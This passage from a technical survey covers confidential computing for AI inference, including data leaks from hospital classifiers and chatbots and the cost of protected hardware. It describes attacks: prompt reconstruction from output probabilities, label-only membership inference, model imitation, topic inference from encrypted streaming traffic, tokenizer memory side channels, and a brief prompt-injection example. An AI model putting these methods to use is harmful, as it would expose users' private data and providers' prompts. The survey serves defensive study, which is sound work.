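Withholding the probabilities would have prevented most, but not all, of these recoveries. Releasing them for only the first token would have helped less, since one token's probabilities were enough to recover 24% of the prompts in the first row. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 did better because its developers trained it more thoroughly for safety and for following instructions, so results for Llama 2 may overstate the risk for newer models.

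A company's fixed instructions are more exposed than one user's question. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) points out that a customer can collect many answers that depend on the same instructions, whereas someone who intercepts a user's reply may have only one. With enough samples, an attacker can estimate the missing probabilities, and *Language Model Inversion* (2023) reports that text alone can be enough to reconstruct a prompt this way. Capping the number of answers each customer gets would limit the sampling, but customers could pool their answers.

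### Labels alone

Hiding a model's confidence scores does not necessarily prevent membership inference. The attack originally relied on those scores, because models are often more confident about records they were trained on. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* that labels alone can be enough.

The attack measures confidence indirectly. If a model is confident about a record, its label usually stays the same when the record is changed slightly. The attacker submits many slightly altered versions and checks how often the label changes. If it rarely changes, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. For a classifier trained only on cancer patients, this would reveal that the person in the record had cancer.

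The researchers compared the attack with one that used scores, and tested both against MemGuard, a defence that alters the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Training data | Attack with scores | Attack with scores, against MemGuard | Attack with labels only, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
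| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Locations (places people visited) | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

The label-only attack used 10,000 queries here. For images, a related attack matched the score-based one with about 2,500 queries, which cost around $0.25 per image. A rule of one answer per X-ray would stop these attacks only if the enclave recognised every altered copy of the original.

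Even one answer can help an attacker work out whether a record was in the training data. If a classifier labels every training record correctly but only 70% of new ones, the attacker can guess that a record was in the training data whenever its label is correct. On an equal mix of training and new records, this guess is right 65% of the time.

In the TEESlice experiments, membership inference against a fully enclosed model did no better than guessing. The attacker trained a copy of the model on a small number of labels and examined the copy's scores, so this result does not show that the model would resist an attacker who queried it with thousands of altered images.

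The label-only results may overstate the danger for larger models. The experiments used small training sets, which make models memorise more, and all the attacks weakened as the sets grew. *OSLO* (2024) adds that label-only attacks usually need many queries and identify few training-set members if the attacker can accept only a few false positives.

Only differential privacy and strong regularisation (a training penalty on large weights) consistently reduced the leak, and both lowered accuracy. A model trained with differential privacy matched the accuracy of an unprotected model only with an epsilon above 100, which guarantees practically no privacy. Starting from a model already trained on public data gave a much better compromise between privacy and accuracy.

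### Text alone

A language model can memorise passages of its training data and later repeat them. If the company had trained its report writer on patient records, the model could quote one patient's record in another patient's report. Withholding probabilities would not prevent this, nor would encryption, because the hospital receiving the report would decrypt it and could read the quotation. Restricting the output to a fixed list of findings would prevent it but would also rule out written reports. If the company needs written reports, it can remove identifying details from the records before training or train with differential privacy. A filter could block exact quotations but might miss paraphrases.

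A customer can also imitate the model by training a copy on its answers. No limit on the form of the answers can fully prevent this, because the imitator uses the same answers that honest customers pay for. Limiting how many answers each account can get makes imitation slower and more expensive, but an imitator can open several accounts.

Checking queries for signs of model stealing, as ETSI recommends, may not be enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can often defeat published detectors. A hospital that copied the model by querying it with ordinary X-rays would be especially hard to detect, since its queries would look normal.

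### The size and timing of streamed text

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Common encryption methods hide the text but add the same number of bytes to every message, so an observer can subtract that number to get the length of the original. If each word were one token, "No sign of cancer" would appear as the lengths 2, 4, 2, 6. The host and anyone else who can watch the connection to the customer can see these lengths.

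In 2024, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to guess the text from such lengths. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), they reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify only the topic, which is possible even when a service sends several tokens together. They tested 28 commercial models as follows:

1. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times.
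2. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora.
3. They recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies.
4. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations, and tested them on versions of the question that the classifiers had not seen.

Each classifier's score depended on how many of the target conversations it caught and how many of its alarms were correct. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest result was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

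Real surveillance is harder because the target topic is rare. The researchers estimated how well the classifier would perform with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, it could catch 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm. When it had to catch half of them, the share of correct alarms fell from 100% to 10.5% for several models. These estimates rest on few observations, and a single false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would explain that drop.

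The researchers also measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which resisted them more than most models:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Insert fake messages at random intervals | 98.1% | 93.3% |

*Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the research, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service now add a field of random text to each message, that Mistral uses a similar method, and that xAI has also deployed protections. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that judgement. In the main experiment, almost all the classifier's alarms for an Azure model with a similar score were false once it tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. However, the attack improved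 as the researchers collected more data, so the judgement may not hold against a better-equipped observer.

Random padding leaves the timing visible, and timing can reveal a lot when a service uses speculative decoding, in which a faster process predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Correct predictions arrive together, so the timing depends on the text. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) used these patterns to identify users' queries. Even with the model's randomness setting at 1.0, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, depending on the decoding method, compared with 2% for random guessing. The proposed defences were padding and sending tokens in groups.

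Traffic can also reveal what a group of AI agents is doing. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic from small open models on their own server. A classifier was 97.7% accurate at identifying which of ten models had answered and 76.7% accurate at identifying which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent. For teams of agents, it was up to 90.7% accurate at identifying which of ten kinds of task they were doing. The observer knew all the possible categories in advance and could tell where each interaction began and ended, which would be harder on a busy network.

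Errors and refusals can leak information in the same way. During the *Whisper Leak* experiment, some providers' content filters rejected certain questions. If a rejection is shorter or faster than a normal reply, an observer can tell that the question was blocked, even without reading the message.

The enclave could prevent most of these leaks by sending every reply, including errors, as one message of fixed length after a fixed time. Users would then have to wait for the whole answer. Limiting the answer's content would help less. If the enclave released only "yes" or "no" without padding, the host could tell the answer from its length alone.

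### Memory access patterns

The host can also learn about a prompt before the model starts to answer. A program called a tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens by looking up letters and combinations of letters in tables. The TEE encrypts the tables, but the host can observe which parts the tokenizer reads.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, describe an attack called TDXRay that reconstructs prompts this way from a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX:

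1. The host sends prompts of its own to learn where each table entry is in memory. The positions stay the same until the program restarts.
2. When a user's prompt arrives, the host controls access to memory pages and monitors the processor's cache. This shows which 64-byte blocks the tokenizer reads.
3. The host matches the blocks to table entries and follows the tokenizer's published rules to rebuild the text.

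For the letters "BPE", the lookups first reveal B, P and E, and then the pairs the tokenizer tries to join. The next round of lookups shows which pair it joined. The reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals across several model families.

To prevent this attack, the tokenizer has to read its tables in a pattern that does not depend on the prompt. Limiting, encrypting or padding the reply would not have stopped it. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic method for hiding which entries a program reads, can do this, but a standard version made users wait about three times as long for the first token. Because the tables never change, Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, can keep several shuffled copies and reshuffle one while the others are in use. For prompts of typical length, OTRO added no noticeable delay with most of the models they tested. The host can still see how long the prompt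 is, unless the system pads it to a standard length.

### A test on current models

Many of these experiments used old models, such as ada, Llama 2 and small image classifiers. Most also tested one attack against one kind of answer, so their results do not show how much a complete release policy would leak. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) says that researchers have not systematically studied side channels from attention, stored context or speculative decoding in TEEs.

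A more useful test would start with a current model and a stated policy. The policy might allow each customer 10,000 text answers of up to 500 tokens, without probabilities or a bias setting, and require the enclave to send each answer at a fixed length. One group of testers would act as customers and try to imitate the model, recover its hidden instructions, and identify training records with a false-positive rate of at most one in 1,000. Another group would control the host and try to infer the topics of other people's conversations from traffic and memory access.

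The testers would compare their results with what they could achieve without the service, then repeat the test, changing one limit at a time. If customers gained little from 10,000 answers, the company could rely on this policy and a well-enforced boundary. If customers could build a good copy from those answers, better isolation would not help, and the company would have to sell fewer answers or accept that customers can imitate its model.

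## What strict release control costs ordinary software

Strict release control can slow a service, remove detail that later software needs, and leave results in a form that ordinary programs cannot use. Recent hardware has made the slowdown small for many AI services. The other two problems come from the release policy, so faster hardware does not reduce them.

### Speed in the data centre

NVIDIA says its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal inference performance in confidential mode, which keeps the whole model inside the protected area. It tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open language model, on an HGX B300 server with Intel TDX. Turning on confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

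Four other teams published measurements in 2026. Asad and Grunseid tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Verma and Drean tested the B300 in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, as did Yin and Wang in *The Serialized Bridge*. Wang, Waqas and Smith used an older H100 in Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. None of the teams works for NVIDIA, although Verma and Drean's company, Tinfoil, sells private AI services. Each team's baseline was the same type of GPU with confidential mode off.

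| Test | Hardware | Model and software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | 1.5% less throughput on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | One or eight B300s | Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 | About 1% more time per token with the best tuned software, 30% to over 100% with untuned software |
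| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several models, mostly standard software | 1.1% less throughput at light load, 13–27% at heavier loads |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17% less throughput |

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delays arise when the main processor and the GPU communicate, because their commands and data pass through an encrypted staging area.

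Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one command took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. Their imitation of a language model needed about 181 commands per step. When the program sent them one at a time, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as in normal mode. Recording the sequence beforehand and replaying it with a single command reduced that ratio to 1.04.

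Software also normally prepares the next token while it collects the last one from the GPU. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the transfer to finish. Yin and Wang moved this wait to a separate thread and recovered up to 92% of the lost throughput. Changing one setting recovered 57%.

Other work slows down more. Training was 10–13% slower on Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s and 18–32% slower in Verma and Drean's tests. An H100 running Qwen3-30B-A3B could complete at most 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode, compared with 1.01 without it. Wang and colleagues advise operators of similar machines to plan for 15–25% more capacity.

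A model can also run inside a TEE without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that TDX and SGX reduced Llama 2's throughput by less than 10% compared with the same processor without protection. Spreading the model over two processors raised TDX's overhead to 12–24%. These figures don't contradict the fourteenfold slowdown measured by Batan Arachchige and colleagues, who compared a protected processor with an unprotected GPU.

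### Speed on phones

TrustZone systems are short of memory and usually cannot use the phone's AI accelerator. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of lacking an accelerator in *TZ-LLM*, using an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with a Rockchip RK3588 chip and 16 gigabytes of memory. Without the accelerator, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt inside the TEE. Starting up and loading the model took another 11.6 seconds.

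TZ-LLM borrows memory from the ordinary operating system only when needed. It loads and decrypts the next weights while the chip computes with the current ones. The accelerator's full driver, which has about 60,000 lines of code, stays outside the TEE and schedules the work, while a driver of about 1,000 lines inside the TEE runs the protected jobs on the accelerator.

The TZ-LLM tests used four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with an unprotected model that also loaded its weights from storage for each request, TZ-LLM delivered the first token 5.2–28.3% later on average and wrote the rest 1.3–4.9% more slowly. Compared with an unprotected model already in memory, it took up to 8.5 times as long to deliver the first token for short prompts, but only 13–19% longer for 512-token prompts. Keeping a model in memory is realistic only if the phone can leave several gigabytes occupied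 all the time.

Other apps slow down too, because the operating system has to move their data out of the borrowed memory. Scores on a general benchmark fell by up to 6.7% while the model was processing prompts.

Moon and colleagues tested ASGARD, their enclave with its own access to the accelerator, on the related RK3588S chip. For six small image and text models, each request took between 1.36% less and 6.07% more time than without protection. MobileNetV1, one of the six, ran 4.3 times as fast as under an imitation of ShadowNet, which spends much of its time disguising data and switching in and out of the TEE.

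### When splitting a model still makes sense

These findings largely remove speed as a reason to release intermediate results, provided the accelerator can work inside the protected area. A service with confidential GPUs and tuned software loses a few percent of its speed, whereas TEESlice was much slower than an unprotected GPU. KingsGuard showed on small programs that a separate check on releases can also add little overhead.

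Splitting may still suit people whose GPU has no TEE and app developers on phones. Those developers may have no other option, because TZ-LLM changes both the ordinary operating system and the one inside the TEE, which the phone's maker controls.

The benchmarks do not show that the faster systems are secure. Asad and Grunseid measured only performance, and Wang and colleagues ran their H100 tests without Secure Boot, which checks start-up software. Yin and Wang say that a customer renting several B300s cannot yet use attestation to check the software that controls the connections between them.

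### What less detailed answers lose

Later software may need a classifier's exact scores, even though rounding or withholding them does not change which finding the classifier ranks highest. Suppose the hospital estimates how many of 10,000 patients have a rare tumour by adding up their tumour scores. If every score is an accurate probability of 0.004, the estimate is 40. If the enclave rounds the scores to two decimals, each becomes 0.00 and the estimate is zero.

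If the enclave releases only labels, the hospital cannot later apply a different threshold to the same results. If it decided to recheck every patient with a pneumonia score above 0.3, it would have to run the X-rays again to find them, and a policy of one answer per X-ray would forbid that. However, many programs never need a score, such as the Android apps that Zhang and colleagues checked.

Noise does more damage when programs combine results. If ten hospitals each publish a count whose noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 8.9. An enclave that combined the records first and added noise once would keep it at 2.8. Noise also distorts small counts the most, relative to their size. More than a third of the time, the same noise would change a true count of 2 by at least 2.

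The loss of accuracy also depends on where the designer applies the limit. Noise during training lowered the accuracy of Hynes and colleagues' image classifiers by a few percentage points, and Slalom's rounding inside the network reduced such classifiers' accuracy even less. The same rounding changed most of the tokens in a language model's answers, so an engineer could no longer test new software by checking that its answers match the old ones exactly.

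### What engineers can no longer measure

NVIDIA's confidential mode restricts precise timers on the GPU because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing function could return negative durations. NVIDIA's profiler also stops recording GPU activity, so engineers cannot see which operation is slow. The researchers had to turn on the GPU's debug mode to time individual commands, and this slowed the system.

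The missing timers can make the service slower. Some software times several versions of an operation at startup and then uses the fastest, so wrong timings can lead it to choose a slow one. NVIDIA describes a fix that uses another clock on the GPU.

Faults are also easy to misread. One of Asad and Grunseid's early tests suggested a loss of 16%, but the real figure was 2%. Earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state, so the researchers had to restart the machine before each test to get reliable results.

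Tools for studying how a model works also run into delays, because they read values inside the network and have to send the GPU its commands one by one, which is the slow method in confidential mode. In Verma and Drean's tests, switching to this method added 25 to 35 percentage points to the delay per token.

### Results that ordinary programs cannot use

If the enclave seals a finding or encrypts it for the hospital, programs on the host can store it but do little else. A record system in the cloud cannot list the patients with pneumonia, because well-designed encryption encrypts the same word differently each time. Encryption that always turned "pneumonia" into the same code would allow the search, but it would also show the operator which patients share a diagnosis. Homomorphic encryption lets programs calculate with encrypted data, but according to *Confidential LLM Inference*, it can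 make computation up to 10,000 times slower and data up to 10,000 times larger.

The simplest remedy is to decrypt results on the user's device. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) describes a chat system that does this with a temporary key shared by the user's device and an attested H100 enclave. In the hospital, the doctor's computer could decrypt the finding and display it with ordinary software, but malicious software on that computer could also read the finding. To search every patient's results, the computer would have to download and decrypt them all, or keep its own index.

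A protected display path would also keep the finding from the device's ordinary operating system. TrustZone can reserve hardware for the TEE, as TZ-LLM does with an accelerator, and a phone could reserve its screen in the same way while the TEE displays the finding. But the ordinary system could not then take a screenshot, copy the finding into another app or read it aloud to a blind user. The TEE would have to provide any of these functions itself, and the display software would become part of the trusted computing base.

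A third option is to move the programs that need the result into the TEE. *Confidential LLM Inference* put a complete document-search system, including an Elasticsearch database, in a TEE with the language model and measured an overhead of about 7%. The hospital could then search its findings without decrypting them outside the TEE. However, the hospital would have to trust the database as well as the classifier and, with TDX, a complete operating system. Each search result would also be a new release, so the policy would have to cover searches.

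Designers can limit this growth but not avoid it. Moon and colleagues removed everything they could from ASGARD's virtual machine, and it still took up 17 megabytes, including the manufacturer's closed accelerator software.

### Logs and abuse monitoring

The operator loses information it would normally use to run the service. If a doctor complains about a strange answer, the company and the cloud provider cannot look up the request. They also cannot read conversations to find people who use a language model for fraud. NHIMG's *Verifiable AI inference shifts privacy from promise to proof* adds that encrypting prompts until they reach the enclave disables features that need readable text outside it, such as web search and memory.

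An enclave can do some of the monitoring itself. According to Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ*, the company may receive a flag that a conversation broke its rules, along with the conversation's identifier, but not the text. Tinfoil can link the flag to the customer's account, so even this small release may suggest something serious about the customer. The company cannot check whether the flag is correct unless the customer provides the text.

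### AI agents need to contact the outside world

An AI agent uses outside services to complete tasks, and every request it sends them from an enclave is a release. Shabista, Gupta and Raunak (2026), in *Shadow Data in Tool Calls*, give the example of a home agent that sends a weather service the exact location of the user's doctor's office to check the weather there. In preliminary tests of a prototype, most of the agent's tool calls revealed personal or sensitive information in the request alone.

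Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes an agent that plans a dinner for six. The agent reads the user's messages to learn who is free and who has allergies, and it might then send thirty facts about the guests to a search service. Those facts would leave the TEE even if it worked perfectly. A stranger could also email hidden instructions that trick the agent into revealing private data, an attack known as prompt injection.

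One response is to keep the agent off the internet. A reader commenting on the *Cryptography Engineering* post says that Apple does this with Siri, whose agents use an index of web content that Apple maintains. The reader relied on press reports and was still waiting for Apple's technical description. An agent limited to such an index reveals nothing to outside search companies, but it cannot book a table without some other connection.

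Tinfoil allows searches and tries to remove personal information from them. Tinfoil's *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026) explains the process:

1. A language model in the enclave writes a search query based on the conversation.
2. A second model, also in the enclave, blocks the query if it finds personal information and tells the user why.
3. The enclave sends the remaining queries over an encrypted connection to Exa, a search company that has agreed not to store them. All customers share one access key, so Exa cannot tell who asked.

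Tinfoil tested the filter on customer-support conversations that produced 1,955 queries. The filter blocked 55, four of them wrongly, and missed two that contained personal information. On a separate set of 1,000 texts containing personal information, it caught 95%. Most of the queries containing personal information in the first test occurred when users asked the model to verify a particular bank account or identity document. Blocking these queries protected the users' data but also prevented the searches they had requested.

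Tinfoil decided against asking users to approve each query. One question can lead to several searches, so users would tire of approving them, and long tasks would stop whenever the user was away. The company admits that if a court compelled both Tinfoil and Exa to cooperate, they could link users to queries by matching the timing of messages. It considers prompt injection a minor risk because Exa returns reputable sources, but it reports no test of this.

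Other designs check the agent's actions with a program that the agent cannot change. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which runs many agents at the lowest privilege level inside one confidential virtual machine. A more privileged program checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy that the user submits with the task. The user gets back the result and a log that reveals any later tampering. The paper reports that Omega stopped a range of attacks in a security benchmark.

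A hospital could use such a policy to let an agent look up drug interactions but not send email. Omega does not control what the drug database does with the query, and an allowed free-text query could still contain a patient's name.

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, control which data tools give the agent. The data's owner sets the maximum that any agent may receive, and the rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. The design does not require a TEE but could be used in one. Millstone and colleagues warn that removing a field guarantees only that one value is missing from one run. For example, an agent that never receives a diagnosis could still infer it from a prescription and mention it in a search.

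### The hospital classifier under three policies

Suppose the hospital and the company are choosing among three policies for the classifier with 1,000 findings. The enclave encrypts individual results for the hospital but publishes noisy totals. The researcher works outside the hospital and studies lung disease.

| Policy | Operator | Doctor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | Can run and bill the service but cannot read, search or check the results | Can see how certain the classifier is and compare other possible findings | Can try different thresholds and check the scores' accuracy, if the hospital shares individual results |
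| Label only | Same as for full scores | Can see only the likeliest finding | Can count findings and compare them with confirmed diagnoses, if the hospital shares individual results |
| Noisy totals | Can display, search and combine the totals with ordinary software | Cannot use them to diagnose a patient | Can compare large groups without seeing individual results, until the release budget runs out |

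A patient's two highest scores might be 0.48 for pneumonia and 0.46 for a tumour. If the system released full scores, the doctor would see that the two were nearly tied and might order another scan. If it released only the label "pneumonia", the doctor might not. The noisy totals would count this patient under pneumonia but give the doctor no information about the case.

The company has a reason to prefer labels, since full scores make its classifier easier to copy. The researcher may be satisfied with totals for pneumonia but would learn little from them about a tumour that affects two patients a year.

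The hospital can give different recipients different outputs. The enclave could send the doctor the two most likely findings, with scores to two decimal places, and publish noisy totals for the researcher and the operator. The doctor would see the possible tumour, and each answer would carry about 33 bits instead of the 32,000 in a full set of scores.
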